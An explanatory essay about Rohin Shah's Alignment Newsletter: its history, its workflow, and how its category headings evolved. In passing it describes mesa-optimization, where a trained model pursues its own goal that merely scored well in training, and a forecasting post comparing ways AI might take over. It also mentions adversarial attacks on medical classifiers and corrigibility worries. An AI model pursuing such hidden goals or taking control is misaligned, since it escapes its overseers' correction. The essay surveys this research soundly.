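# The Alignment Newsletter's categories as a map of AI alignment research

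## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and how did it summarise research?

The Alignment Newsletter was an email publication in which Rohin Shah summarised new research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Shah was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when it began. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 and the last known one, #173, in July 2022. Readers often cite issues by number, as in "AN #105". In a typical issue, Shah collected recent papers, blog posts and news, sorted them under headings such as interpretability or forecasting, and gave many of them a short summary followed by his own opinion.

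Researchers call this kind of work distillation, which means explaining existing research so that others can understand it faster than they would from the original. It was especially needed in alignment because much of the writing appeared on blogs and forums, where ordinary academic search tools are little help.

### From an internal email to a paid team

The newsletter began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. At a CHAI seminar, someone proposed that members take turns finding new papers and sharing them with the group. Shah was already finding papers for his own notes, so he volunteered to do it for everyone. He added a summary of each item and advice on who should read it, because he thought this would save his colleagues even more time.

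Shah sent the emails only within CHAI for a little under two months, as a trial. By the fourth email he found he could not summarise every link, so he began sending some without a summary. He also did more sorting into categories. He wanted a polished product before going public because he thought people have limited willingness to try new things, and that a newsletter that fizzled out would leave them less willing to try the next person's project. For the same reason, he privately committed to at least six months of issues, provided that most other people still found them valuable.

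Richard Ngo volunteered as a second writer in September 2018. Dan Hendrycks joined soon after and covered robustness (whether AI systems keep working on unfamiliar or hostile inputs) and uncertainty. Even with three writers, the newsletter slipped to one issue every two weeks in the summer of 2019. That August, *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019) reported a backlog of more than 100 articles. It asked for people likely to write at least 20 summaries each, including four in the first month, and required applicants to submit a sample summary and opinion.

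Lack of time was only part of Shah's reason. He also thought he had developed idiosyncratic beliefs and had become worse at reading a post from its author's point of view. He expected to do worse than before on an "Ideological Turing Test", in which a person has to state an opposing position so well that its supporters cannot tell the person disagrees with it. He hoped more writers would bring in more points of view.

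By 28 September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers and a formal application process, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Everyone who helped could choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had taken over from Shah as publisher. The bigger team got the newsletter back to a weekly schedule. In 2021 nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but more than half of them no longer wrote anything and the rest wrote occasionally, so Shah was again producing most of the content. He still considered the scheme a success. Keeping it going would have meant recruiting new people periodically, and he chose not to because he was by then writing a different style of newsletter.

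Shah had meanwhile moved to the AI company DeepMind, and issues carried a note that the views in them were his own. After #171, in January 2022, nothing appeared for more than five months. In #172, in early July, he apologised, saying he had been very busy and also a bit tired of writing the newsletter. He intended to resume but would not promise a weekly issue. One more issue, #173, followed that month. The newsletter appears to have ended there. #173 was still the last issue on Shah's own list, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), in November 2025, and in February 2026 it was still the last in the audio edition, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, which Robert Miles records.

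### The spreadsheet and the script

A year into the project, Shah suggested that readers think of him as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers who also sent out a weekly changelog, or list of changes. He said they were wrong to see him as the person who summarised a pile of papers every week.

He found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website for sifting through new preprints. By the spring of 2019, Twitter kept showing him attention-grabbing posts instead of academic ones, and Arxiv Sanity had almost stopped working for him. He entered each item he kept in the spreadsheet that served as the newsletter's database, with a category and, if he had written them, a summary and an opinion. A script he wrote then turned the new entries into an email.

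The script also checked for mistakes, stopping with an error if an entry had an opinion but no summary, or if it didn't recognise the summariser's name. Shah had built the system himself, so he could change it easily. When Ngo joined, Shah added a "Summarizer" column and altered a few lines of code. Later he added a tag that the script converted into a link to an earlier entry, which saved him a lot of copying. He also used the database to produce two versions of each issue: a private one for CHAI that included strong criticism, and a public one that the script produced without it.

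The remaining work was publishing, which meant assembling the issue, sending it out for proofreading, fixing typos and updating the database. In 2019 this took Shah about half an hour per issue, and he wanted to hand this job to a publisher.

The weekly email was just one way of using the database. A reader starting a literature review could use the summaries in the relevant category to pick which papers to read in full. Someone who came across an unfamiliar paper could search for its title to see whether Shah had covered it. Shah did this himself a couple of times a week, often to recall what he had once thought of a paper. In 2021 he recommended that busy readers use the newsletter mainly by searching it this way.

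The database had gaps, however. Shah had not gone back to add work from before 2018, and he often passed over good work in agent foundations (the mathematical and conceptual study of what ideal agents are and how they reason) because he found it hard to understand. A literature review that relied on the database would have covered agent foundations less thoroughly than the subjects Shah knew best.

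### Inside an entry

In May 2021, Shah explained that an entry's summary held things the authors would agree with, while the opinion held things he believed, whether or not the authors did. He often let authors comment on both parts before publication, and most were content apart from small corrections.

The rule left Shah some discretion. He usually dropped claims he thought were wrong. If such a claim was central to the article, he kept it in the summary and usually objected to it in the opinion. An author could therefore agree with every sentence of a summary and still find something missing, and readers could not see what Shah had cut.

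Shah's *The Alignment Newsletter #3* (2018) summarises "Implicit extortion", a blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in three sentences. In explicit extortion, an attacker threatens to harm you unless you comply. In implicit extortion, the attacker makes no threat but harms you whenever you fail to do what he wants, so you gradually learn to do it. This is especially hard to deal with because you may not know it is happening.

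The summary ends there, and Shah's own view follows under the words "My opinion." Shah agrees that the problem sounds hard but is not sure that anyone needs to solve it. A victim who notices the extortion can take steps against it, so the attacker would have to be capable enough to avoid detection, and perhaps no such attacker will exist. Summary and opinion are not perfectly separate even here, because only the opinion includes Christiano's argument that humans do not reliably solve the problem either.

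The label had already changed by then. In the first issue, two weeks earlier, the second part of each entry was headed "Should you read it?" and was mostly reading advice. Once the newsletter had several writers, the label included the writer's name, as in "Rohin's opinion".

Shah's published opinions were also milder than his private ones. He had decided before launch to avoid strong attacks on particular pieces of research, partly to avoid alienating people and partly because he distrusted his first impressions. If he disliked a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to its authors. He accepted that holding back some of what he believed made him more likely to give a wrong impression, since a lukewarm opinion in the newsletter could have meant that he privately had a fairly low opinion of the work.

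### From advertisements to explanations

Shah distinguished two kinds of summary, advertisements and explanations. An advertisement describes the problem and the results, with little about how the researchers got from one to the other, so that the reader can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also includes the key insights, with examples and definitions of the jargon, so that the reader can skip the paper. Over the newsletter's life, he wrote fewer advertisements and more explanations.

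The early issues were closer to a reading list. The third has 21 items, of which nine are just titles and one is a pointer to Import AI, another newsletter. One of the other eleven is a highlight, an item that Shah placed at the top because he thought most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading it. It covers a post on iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal to train an AI on the answers of an overseer who has help from earlier versions of that AI. Shah outlines one distinction from the post, between overseers who see a whole problem and overseers who see only a sentence or two at a time. He then admits that he has not captured all the important ideas and tells people to read the post.

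An entry four years later, in #173, covers a DeepMind paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues about how to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger language model and more training data. Shah works through the mathematics. The computing budget, C, is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), N, times the amount of data, D. If the best N grows as C to the power a, and the best D as C to the power b, then a and b must add up to 1, and the question is how the total divides between them.

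He then describes his favorite of the paper's three methods. For each of several compute budgets, the researchers trained models of different sizes and recorded how well each did. They fitted a parabola to each budget's results, and its lowest point gave the best model size for that budget. A curve through all the lowest points gave a = 0.49. The other two methods gave 0.5 and 0.46. If a is 0.5, a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset 3.2 times larger. Under the earlier estimate of a = 0.74, the model would be 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger.

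Few readers would need the paper itself after that, unless they meant to build on it. Partway through, Shah tells them they can skip the rest of the derivation and go to his opinion, where he discusses what the result means for forecasts of powerful AI. Someone who simply extrapolates progress should expect powerful AI sooner, because the same compute now produces a more capable model. But someone who first estimates how large a model is needed, and then how much compute it would take to train, may have to expect it later, because a model of any given size now needs more data and therefore more compute.

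The entry also describes existing models as "significantly overtrained", apparently by mistake, since the figures beneath the summary show that they had seen too little data for their size. The paper's own model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. A wrong word like this does little harm in an advertisement, because an interested reader goes on to the paper, but it matters more in an explanation, which is meant to save the reader from having to do so.

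In 2019 Shah wrote that his summaries and opinions had grown longer and that he did not know exactly why. He thought he might have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries from the start if he had studied other newsletters first. By 2021 he was covering fewer articles per issue because he had become choosier about what alignment researchers needed to know, and he guessed that the total length had stayed about the same.

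Shah eventually devoted some whole issues to a single topic. Issue #80 covered the argument that people might solve AI risk without extra help from longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Issue #121 covered the use of "biological anchors" to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, and #127 covered Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

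### The cost in hours

In the first year, Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue, and Ngo and Hendrycks added two to five hours once they had joined. The issues became more detailed over the year, but Shah's hours stayed roughly the same because the other two took over some of the summarising.

He would have spent some of those hours reading and summarising papers anyway. He estimated the additional work at four or five hours a week at first, rising to between eight and ten as he became less keen to read large numbers of papers. Over the year he spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter, including 300 to 400 that he would otherwise have spent on something else. Those 300 to 400 hours were comparable to the time he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth the time, but he saw a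 real chance that he would change his mind if he better understood what readers were getting from it.

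## What headings did the newsletter use, and what did each contain?

Shah wrote very little about why the newsletter had headings. He decided during the trial at CHAI that sorting was important. In 2019 he said the categories were partly meant to give structure to a "giant wall of text". He also mentioned in passing that he found the database easier to search than other people would, partly because the categories made intuitive sense to him.

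Neither of Shah's retrospectives explains why he chose these categories or how he decided where an item belonged, so readers have to infer his reasoning from where he put things. The second, *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (Shah, 2021), reports that a new design in March 2020 made the newsletter look much less like a wall of text, so the headings presumably mattered less for layout after that.

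He had to put each item in one category, because the database had a single column for it. If an item was also a highlight, its title appeared again under its category heading, with a note that the summary was at the top of the issue.

### The headings in April 2018

The second and third issues, which Shah dated 16 and 23 April 2018, show the scheme near its beginning. The table lists every heading in them and the number of items under each. It omits the three highlights that opened each issue, since they appear again further down.

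| Main heading | Subheadings in #2 | Subheadings in #3 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI alignment | Problems (1); Iterated distillation and amplification (3); Agent foundations (3); Reward learning theory (1); Handling groups of agents (2); Interpretability (1) | Problems (1); Technical agendas and prioritization (1); Iterated distillation and amplification (2); Agent foundations (1); Reward learning (1); Handling groups of agents (2) |
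| Near-term concerns | Adversarial examples (1) | Security (1) |
| AI strategy and policy | None (4 items) | None (1 item) |
| AI capabilities | Reinforcement learning (2); Deep learning (2) | Reinforcement learning (2); Deep learning (3); Machine learning (2); AGI theory (1); Critiques (1); Miscellaneous (1) |
| News | None (1 item) | None (1 item) |

Alignment makes up about half of issue #2, but issue #3 has eight items under alignment and ten under AI capabilities. The subheadings also differ between the two issues, probably because Shah used a subheading only when he had something to put under it.

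### Technical AI alignment

Shah used the heading "Problems" for posts about what alignment is and what might go wrong. The item in #2 is Paul Christiano's "Clarifying 'AI alignment'", which limits the term to what an AI is trying to do. An AI aligned in this sense can still make mistakes, such as misjudging when it is acceptable to interrupt someone. Christiano thought preventing catastrophic mistakes was also important, but less urgent than getting the AI to try to do the right thing. The item in #3 is his post on implicit extortion.

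The heading "Technical agendas and prioritization" suggests research plans and arguments about what to work on first. Its only item in April was a paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and a colleague that compares alignment to the economics of contracts. Ideally, an employer's contract would specify the best behaviour in every possible situation. Nobody can write such a contract, so real ones are incomplete, and people rely on a shared common-sense understanding of what society will and won't accept. Similarly, nobody can write a reward function (the score an AI is trained to maximise) that covers every case, and the gap between what we write and what we want produces misalignment. The paper concludes that AI systems will have to learn that common sense too. It describes the problem more than it sets out a research plan, and Shah could reasonably have filed it under "Problems".

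Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification had its own subheading. In that proposal, the overseer splits a hard question into easier ones for copies of the current AI to answer. In issue #2, Shah summarised an objection by Wei Dai about corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it). Supporters hope that each small question will be too simple to contain an "attack", an input that makes the AI misbehave. Dai worried that an AI working on tiny questions without their context would take people very literally and lack common sense, and so might stop being corrigible. It could try to learn corrigible behaviour by watching how people treat each other, but large pieces of what it observes could contain attacks, and small pieces would again leave it too literal. Shah agreed that splitting up tasks sacrifices a lot of capability, but said that the analysis in terms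 of large and small pieces mostly confused him.

"Agent foundations" covered mathematical work on ideal agents. It was also the name of a research program at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI's *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) describes Scott Garrabrant as the program's research lead. The four items in #2 and #3 are listed without summaries, which fits Shah's admission that he found this work hard to understand. One of them, "Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles", concerns imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. A later MIRI newsletter listed this post and another of the four among its new research write-ups.

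One example, from #16 that July, is a game in which two agents must each choose X or Y. If both choose X they get 1, if both choose Y they get *u*, which is between 0 and 2, and if they choose differently they get nothing. They can agree on a plan beforehand, but then each observes *u* with a little noise and acts alone. When *u* is 0 they should choose X, and when it is 2 they should choose Y. Because of the noise, an agent's probability of choosing X can't jump from one to zero as *u* rises, so at some value in between it is one half. There the two agents match with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. They can do much better if both see the same random number after observing *u*, because they can use it to make the same choice. Shah called this a cool result but would not speculate about its relevance to alignment, since it was not his area.

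Work on reward learning tries to get an AI to learn what people want, so that nobody has to write it down in full. Issue #2 had the heading "Reward learning theory", with a post by Stuart Armstrong on how far utility functions and reward functions are equivalent, and #3 had "Reward learning". These may have been two categories or one that Shah renamed. By #57, *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, the newsletter had a heading called "Learning human intent".

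The one item under "Reward learning" in #3 is an odd fit. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues studied shared autonomy, in which an AI helps a person carry out a task. They trained the AI to choose actions based on both its observations and the person's control input. In Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. As Shah describes it, the method has no separate step in which the AI works out a reward function. Another difference, which Shah himself pointed out, is that in typical reward learning the person can leave once the AI has learned the reward and performs well, whereas in shared autonomy the AI still needs the person in order to do the task.

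The same issue has a paper by Zeyu Zheng and colleagues whose method does learn a reward function, but Shah filed it under AI capabilities. Their system trains on the sum of the true reward and a learned "intrinsic" reward, which is adjusted to improve the system's score on the true reward. The method doesn't involve learning what any person wants. So Shah seems to have used "Reward learning" for research on how an AI could serve a particular person, whether or not it learned a reward, and to have left out reward learning that only improved performance.

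"Handling groups of agents" covered two largely unrelated subjects. One was how several AI systems behave when they learn or negotiate together, as in Kris Cao and colleagues' "Emergent Communication through Negotiation". The other was how to combine the wishes of many people, as in Jameson Quinn's primer on voting theory, a highlight in #2. Voting theory studies how to turn voters' preferences into a single outcome. It has many impossibility results, though some methods do reasonably well in practice.

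Shah's opinion of the primer suggests that it could have gone under reward learning instead. He said that an AI would have to combine people's preferences somehow, but perhaps not immediately, since it could start by copying what humans do and develop its own theory of voting later. Anyone doing reward learning, however, would "have to confront this problem head on". Shah expected the problems Quinn described to carry over to AI better than the solutions, which people had designed for settings such as presidential elections.

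The #16 coordination puzzle also involves a group, though of only two agents, and the database lists that post under agent foundations. Shah seems to have chosen that category based on the kind of mathematics, or on the community that was writing it.

"Interpretability" is about making AI systems that people can understand. Its item in #2, "Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning" by Abhinav Verma and colleagues, does this by replacing a neural network with a short program. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The researchers searched a defined space of possible programs for one that earned a high reward. To guide the search, they also trained a neural network on the task and favoured programs whose outputs were closest to the network's. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the program drove almost as well as the network.

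Shah gave three advantages of the program. A person can read it. Researchers can use formal methods to prove things about it, which often isn't possible for a neural network because of its size. It also drove much better than the network on a track not used in training. Shah called this last advantage "perhaps most importantly" the reason to value the program, because he expected AI to need something like a preference for program-like solutions to cope with new situations. He admitted he was a bit biased because he had thought about this area a lot. So he filed the paper by its title and most obvious feature, although he recommended it mainly because the programs generalise. With a different emphasis, it could have gone under reinforcement learning, in the capabilities part of the issue.

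### The other main headings

Near-term concerns had one item in #2 and one in #3, both about fooling neural networks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The item in #2, listed under "Adversarial examples", was a method for making networks harder to fool. The item in #3, listed under "Security", was "Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems", by Samuel Finlayson and colleagues. This paper is also about adversarial examples, but Shah may have chosen "Security" because the paper considers attacks on a particular industry.

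The main item under AI strategy and policy was OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Shah was very excited by this and took it as a sign that the important developers could cooperate and avoid a race. The other items that fortnight included a congressional hearing, an article on Chinese technology policy, and an essay on the pace of progress in graphics chips, which would have fit equally well under the AI capabilities heading.

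The "AI capabilities" heading covered general progress in AI, some of which was relevant to safety. Shah listed TensorFlow Probability, a software library for building models that express uncertainty, under "Machine learning", but said the approach behind it might make safety easier to reason about. "Critiques" contained an essay by Michael Jordan, a Berkeley computer scientist, who argued that researchers should work directly on systems that improve people's lives rather than on imitating human intelligence. Shah agreed that the media exaggerated both human-like AI and its risks, but suspected that he and Jordan disagreed about how near such AI was or when to start thinking about the dangers.

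The news heading had MIRI's newsletter one week and the winners of an alignment research prize the next.

### How Shah divided the field

The headings sort entries in several ways. "Problems" and "Handling groups of agents" group them by the difficulty they address, "Reinforcement learning" and "Deep learning" by technique, and "News" and "Critiques" by the kind of text. Some categories also overlap. Deep learning and reinforcement learning are both parts of machine learning, which had its own subheading beside theirs in #3.

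Two of the alignment subheadings correspond to particular researchers' approaches. Agent foundations was MIRI's name for its own program, and MIRI described iterated distillation and amplification as Christiano's "general approach to alignment". Giving one researcher's proposal its own subheading was practical, since it accounted for five of the 19 alignment items in the two issues, more than any other subheading. It also kept objections next to the proposal, including Dai's post and Vaniver's "My confusions with Paul's Agenda". Shah did not put everything Christiano wrote there, as the two posts under "Problems" show.

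The drawback was that general ideas could be filed under one researcher's plan. In "Two guarantees", Christiano proposed that alignment research aim for an AI with good average behaviour and acceptable worst-case behaviour. Shah liked this and hoped people could apply it to other AI systems, but he filed it under iterated distillation and amplification, presumably because Christiano went on to discuss how amplification might meet the two guarantees.

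The heading "Near-term concerns" groups research by when people expect the harm. It stood outside technical AI alignment, so an attack on a medical classifier did not count as alignment research, however technical it was, and a reader who looked only under alignment would have missed it. Shah must have thought such work was relevant, because his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* lists adversarial examples and interpretability together as areas relevant to alignment that he had not followed closely. In April 2018 he had filed interpretability under alignment and adversarial examples outside it, even though interpretability tools would be useful in the near term too.

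Corrigibility had no subheading in these issues, and two related posts by Armstrong were filed under different categories. In "The limits of corrigibility" (#2), a billionaire asks an AI how to choose between charities. Depending on the answer, he might come to care most about effective altruism, low overheads or animals, all of which are compatible with his current values. Armstrong concluded that the AI would first have to work out what the billionaire values, which is hard. Shah thought the post misread Christiano, who saw corrigibility as a matter of the AI's motives as well as outcomes, and filed it under iterated distillation and amplification. Armstrong built on the same argument in a short post that Shah summarised in #22, which asks how a very capable AI could do anything if nearly every action influences people's values. The database lists that post under agent foundations.

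## How did the headings change, and why?

Shah was still adjusting the headings when the newsletter went public in April 2018. In #3, on 23 April, he used the subheading "Reward learning". In #4, a week later, he replaced it with "Learning human intent" and added "Forecasting" to the alignment part of the issue. He was still using both in autumn 2021.

The table gives the earliest and latest known appearance of each heading. It draws on ten issues: #2, #3, #4 and #11 from 2018, #40 and #57 from 2019, #94 and #105 from 2020, and #149 and #166 from 2021. Shah may have used any of these headings earlier or later than the dates shown.

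| Heading | Level | Earliest known | Latest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI alignment | Main | April 2018 (#2) | Autumn 2021 (#166) |
| Near-term concerns | Main | April 2018 (#2) | April 2018 (#3) |
| AI strategy and policy | Main | April 2018 (#2) | Mid-2020 (#105) |
| AI capabilities | Main | April 2018 (#2) | April 2018 (#4) |
| Other progress in AI | Main | April 2020 (#94) | May 2021 (#149) |
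| News | Main | April 2018 (#2) | Autumn 2021 (#166) |
| Problems | Alignment | April 2018 (#2) | May 2021 (#149) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Alignment | April 2018 (#2) | April 2018 (#3) |
| Iterated amplification sequence | Alignment | January 2019 (#40) | January 2019 (#40) |
| Value learning sequence | Alignment | January 2019 (#40) | January 2019 (#40) |
| Agent foundations | Alignment | April 2018 (#2) | Mid-2020 (#105) |
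| Reward learning theory | Alignment | April 2018 (#2) | April 2018 (#4) |
| Reward learning | Alignment | April 2018 (#3) | April 2018 (#3) |
| Learning human intent | Alignment | April 2018 (#4) | Autumn 2021 (#166) |
| Handling groups of agents | Alignment | April 2018 (#2) | April 2020 (#94) |
| Interpretability | Alignment | April 2018 (#2) | April 2018 (#2) |
| Technical agendas and prioritization | Alignment | April 2018 (#3) | January 2019 (#40) |
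| Forecasting | Alignment | April 2018 (#4) | Autumn 2021 (#166) |
| Preventing bad behavior | Alignment | January 2019 (#40) | Mid-2020 (#105) |
| Robustness | Alignment | Autumn 2021 (#166) | Autumn 2021 (#166) |

A heading may be missing from an issue simply because nothing that week fit under it, so gaps can be misleading. Interpretability, for example, appears in the table only in April 2018, but Shah titled issue #147, from spring 2021, "An overview of the interpretability landscape".

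Gaps also became more likely as Shah included fewer items. Issue #4 has 14 entries, eight of which are just titles. Issue #166 has only seven, all with summaries, so it could fill at most seven headings. Shah later said he stopped including bare links because nobody seemed to click on them. By April 2020 he had also stopped listing highlights a second time under their own categories, so an issue whose only forecasting item was a highlight would have had no forecasting heading.

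Too few issues came out in 2022 to show a trend in the headings. One of them, #172, included several job advertisements.

### New names for old headings

"Learning human intent" suited the research better than "Reward learning" did. The one item under the old heading in #3 was the Lunar Lander study, in which the AI never worked out a reward function. The old name would also have been awkward for the first known item under the new heading, Deepak Pathak and colleagues' "Zero-Shot Visual Imitation", because an AI can imitate a person without expressing what the person wants as a reward. By June 2018, *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (2018) had a paper on following language instructions under the new heading. Shah did not explain the change, but the better fit is a likely reason.

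Issue #4 lists "Reward learning theory" and "Learning human intent" as separate categories. The first contains two posts by Stuart Armstrong, who modelled reward learning as any process that takes the AI's history and current policy (its rule for choosing actions) and assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions. Those probabilities can shift over time, so it isn't obvious what the AI should maximise, and most plausible answers lead it to make plans that it will later have reason to abandon. Shah liked the analysis but found it hard to connect to actual reward learning algorithms, which may be why he kept the two headings separate.

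"Learning human intent" later included work only loosely connected to what people want, such as a paper in #149 on why retraining an AI for a new task sometimes fails. Suppose a robot passes a person on the right and you want it to pass on the left. You can't shift its path a little at a time, because one of the paths in between runs straight into the person. Retraining also works by small steps, and the researchers argued that it gets stuck for the same reason. Their solution, which doesn't involve working out anyone's intentions, was to train first in a simulation without the large penalty for hitting the person, then bring the penalty back gradually.

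By January 2019, Shah was shortening "iterated distillation and amplification" to "iterated amplification", following the researchers' usage. Christiano's paper "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" had introduced the method under the shorter name, and Shah had covered the paper in #30. He covered it again in #40 under "Iterated amplification sequence", because it was now part of a series on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

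#40 also has a heading for the "Value learning sequence", Shah's own series. He told readers to treat the forum's series as though he had highlighted them. These headings grouped posts by where they came from, so similar arguments ended up apart. One of Shah's posts asks whether people will build goal-directed AI, meaning AI that plans how to bring about some outcome. He mostly agreed, for example, that goal-directed AI could exceed human performance, but thought that other designs might do so too. The same issue has a post by a forum user called capybaralet under "Problems". It warns that an AI trained to imitate a person's planning could, through slight errors, turn into a goal-directed planner that does dangerous things. A reader interested in goal-directed AI would have had to look under both headings.

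Sometime between April 2018 and April 2020, Shah renamed the "AI capabilities" category "Other progress in AI". He included this work because he thought a good model of how AI develops would be very useful for alignment research. The new name sounds less like a contest between capabilities and alignment, but he did not give this as his reason for the change.

### Near-term concerns, robustness and inner alignment

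The heading "Near-term concerns" doesn't appear in issues #4, #94, #149 or #166, but this is only weak evidence that Shah dropped it. If he had used it in a random third of issues, there would still have been a (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, chance that none of these four included it.

By autumn 2021, a closely related subject appeared under technical alignment. Issue #166 of the Alignment Newsletter lists a project by Redwood Research, an alignment research group, under the subheading "Robustness". Redwood wanted to stop a language model trained on fan fiction from ever describing someone getting injured, without making its writing worse. It planned to train a classifier to recognise injuries, then use the classifier's judgments as the reward when training the language model. Injuries were a test case, and Redwood hoped to find a general method for making models obey such rules.

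In April 2018, Shah classified attempts to make networks harder to fool as outside alignment. Redwood was also trying to stop a model from failing on unusual inputs, so Shah seems to have changed what he counted as alignment at some point, though it is unclear when. Hendrycks had been covering robustness since autumn 2018, and the word was in the titles of #57 and #66 in 2019, so the heading may be much older than #166.

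Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI pursues the goal its developers trained it on. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimization" for the case in which a trained model is itself an optimiser. Such a model may pursue a goal of its own that happened to produce good results in training. The paper is dated June 2019, so Shah is unlikely to have used the word as a heading much earlier, although Hubinger and colleagues thanked him for his help and he may have known the term before publication. He had already discussed the idea in #40, where he compared capybaralet's worry to the problem of "inner optimizers". Issue #58 led with mesa-optimization soon after the paper came out, and #67 led with inner alignment.

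However, none of the four later issues in the table has a heading for inner alignment, and relevant items are under different headings. In #149, Christiano's "Low-stakes alignment" is under "Problems". He proposed studying the choice of reward function separately by assuming that no small number of decisions could do serious harm. Developers could then keep retraining the AI on new data, and its mistakes in the meantime would not be catastrophic. In #166, "Forecasting" includes a comparison of ways AI might take over that distinguishes between inner and outer misalignment.

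"Forecasting" was broad in other ways too. In #94 it includes a post about why scientists share their results, which Shah could reasonably have filed under AI strategy and policy. In one of the post's models, sharing everything is better than sharing nothing, because it helps everyone reach a discovery sooner without changing who is likely to get there first. But if sharing helps some groups more than others, those that would lose ground have a reason to keep secrets. This suggests that AI developers may share safety research while keeping capabilities research to themselves.

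### The field, the format or Shah himself?

Some changes to the headings followed what researchers were publishing, such as the shorter name for iterated amplification and the headings for forum series. "Preventing bad behavior" may be another example. A paper by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on avoiding side effects was a highlight in #10, in June 2018, and the heading existed by the following January. But a change in the field is unlikely to explain why "Reward learning" became "Learning human intent" during one week of April 2018.

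The rise of large language models, one of the biggest developments of the period, also had little visible effect on the headings. On Shah's list of issues, no title from #54 to #84 mentions a language model, while at least seven of the 33 titles from #141 to #173 concern large language models or products built on them. None of the known headings is for language models. Because most of the headings named a problem or a technique, Shah could file research on a new kind of system under an old heading, as he did with Redwood's project.

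Changes in format explain many of the gaps, since an issue with fewer entries needs fewer headings. They do not explain the new names.

The timing fits Shah's account of his own views better, because most of the heading changes with clear dates come from the period when those views were unsettled. He said in 2021 that when he wrote his first retrospective, after a year and a half in AI safety, he probably still found everything confusing and felt his views were changing wildly every couple of months. They settled soon afterwards. In 2021 he still felt good about what he had said in a conversation in August 2019, but doubted that in August 2019 he would have endorsed a similar conversation from a year earlier.

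This does not show that his views caused the changes. Any new publication is likely to change its categories most in its first months, and Shah never said he changed a heading because he changed his mind. The switch to "Learning human intent" looks more like tidying up. He did say that his views affected which articles he chose, and that choice may have mattered more to readers than the category names.

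### From overview to selection

At first, Shah thought only a fairly small set of subfields, especially reward learning, was particularly relevant, and he tried to cover most of the high-quality work in them. As he learned more, he became excited about many other subfields. He could not keep up with them all, so he began to rely on quick, intuitive judgments about how exciting a paper was likely to be.

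He also said in 2021 that he was in effect choosing articles partly by how much they agreed with his understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would probably pick quite a different set, especially of academic papers. He told readers that the newsletter was still a pretty good source for an overview of the field, but not as good as it had been.

In May 2021, Shah opened #149 with his editorial policy, describing what he did in practice without promising to keep doing it. He generally summarised an article only if it had something conceptually new that the newsletter had not already covered, with decent evidence that it was true, useful or worth considering. He also looked for a plausible way the new knowledge could help an alignment researcher. He would usually leave out a replication, though he could imagine including one if he had not been confident of the original result.

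He still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment. With work that was only relevant to alignment, he left out a lot that he would have considered high quality.

Shah meant the highlights for most technical alignment researchers, so he did not choose them on quality alone. He probably wouldn't have highlighted a paper full of practical tips on training AI with human feedback, even if it was excellent and had a large impact, because many researchers do not work with such systems. He did highlight his editorial policy, even though he thought it probably wouldn't have much impact, because readers needed to know what they were and weren't getting.

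He warned them not to treat his choices as an evaluation of anyone's work, even if they completely deferred to him, because he often misjudged how important a paper was by his own standards.

### Why the number of entries is misleading

The number of entries under a heading is therefore a poor measure of how much research was done. Suppose researchers publish 20 good papers on a subject in one year and Shah summarises 16 of them. Two years later they publish 40, but he has become choosier and summarises 12. The number of entries has fallen by a quarter while the amount of research has doubled. These numbers are invented, but Shah described the same trends in 2021, when he said that there was more alignment-related work than two years earlier and that he was summarising fewer articles per issue.

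His preference for new ideas also made him less likely to cover established subjects. He thought incremental progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, could be very important and still not be worth telling other alignment researchers about. A productive area might therefore have had few entries because its researchers were steadily improving methods the newsletter had already explained.

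Where researchers published probably also mattered. By 2019, Shah's main source of academic papers, Arxiv Sanity, had become unreliable, so posts on the Alignment Forum were probably easier for him to find. Anyone counting entries in the emails would also need to watch for repeats, such as Christiano's paper, which appears in both #30 and #40.

Agent foundations is the clearest case of a heading with too few entries, since Shah often left out good work in that area. In the issues covered by the table, he listed six of the seven items under this heading by title only.

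Shah had trouble with some other abstract work too. *The Alignment Newsletter #11* covers a post about the universal prior, an idealised method of prediction based on every program that could have produced the data. Some researchers worried that such a predictor would give a lot of weight to imaginary universes whose inhabitants make correct predictions to influence whoever uses the predictions. The post argued that this wouldn't happen. He wrote that he had "only a fuzzy understanding" of the subject and declined to give an opinion.

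The only agent foundations item with a summary is John Wentworth's post on abstraction, in #105. Wentworth asked how a description can leave out most of the detail and still give reliable predictions. To predict the pressure of a gas, for example, you need the number of molecules and their average energy, but not the position of each one. He suggested keeping only the information that affects things far away. When you type 3+4 into a calculator, the exact voltages inside hardly affect anything beyond the circuit, but the answer does. Shah liked the idea and compared it to encapsulation, a principle of software design, so in this case he could connect the theory to something he already knew.

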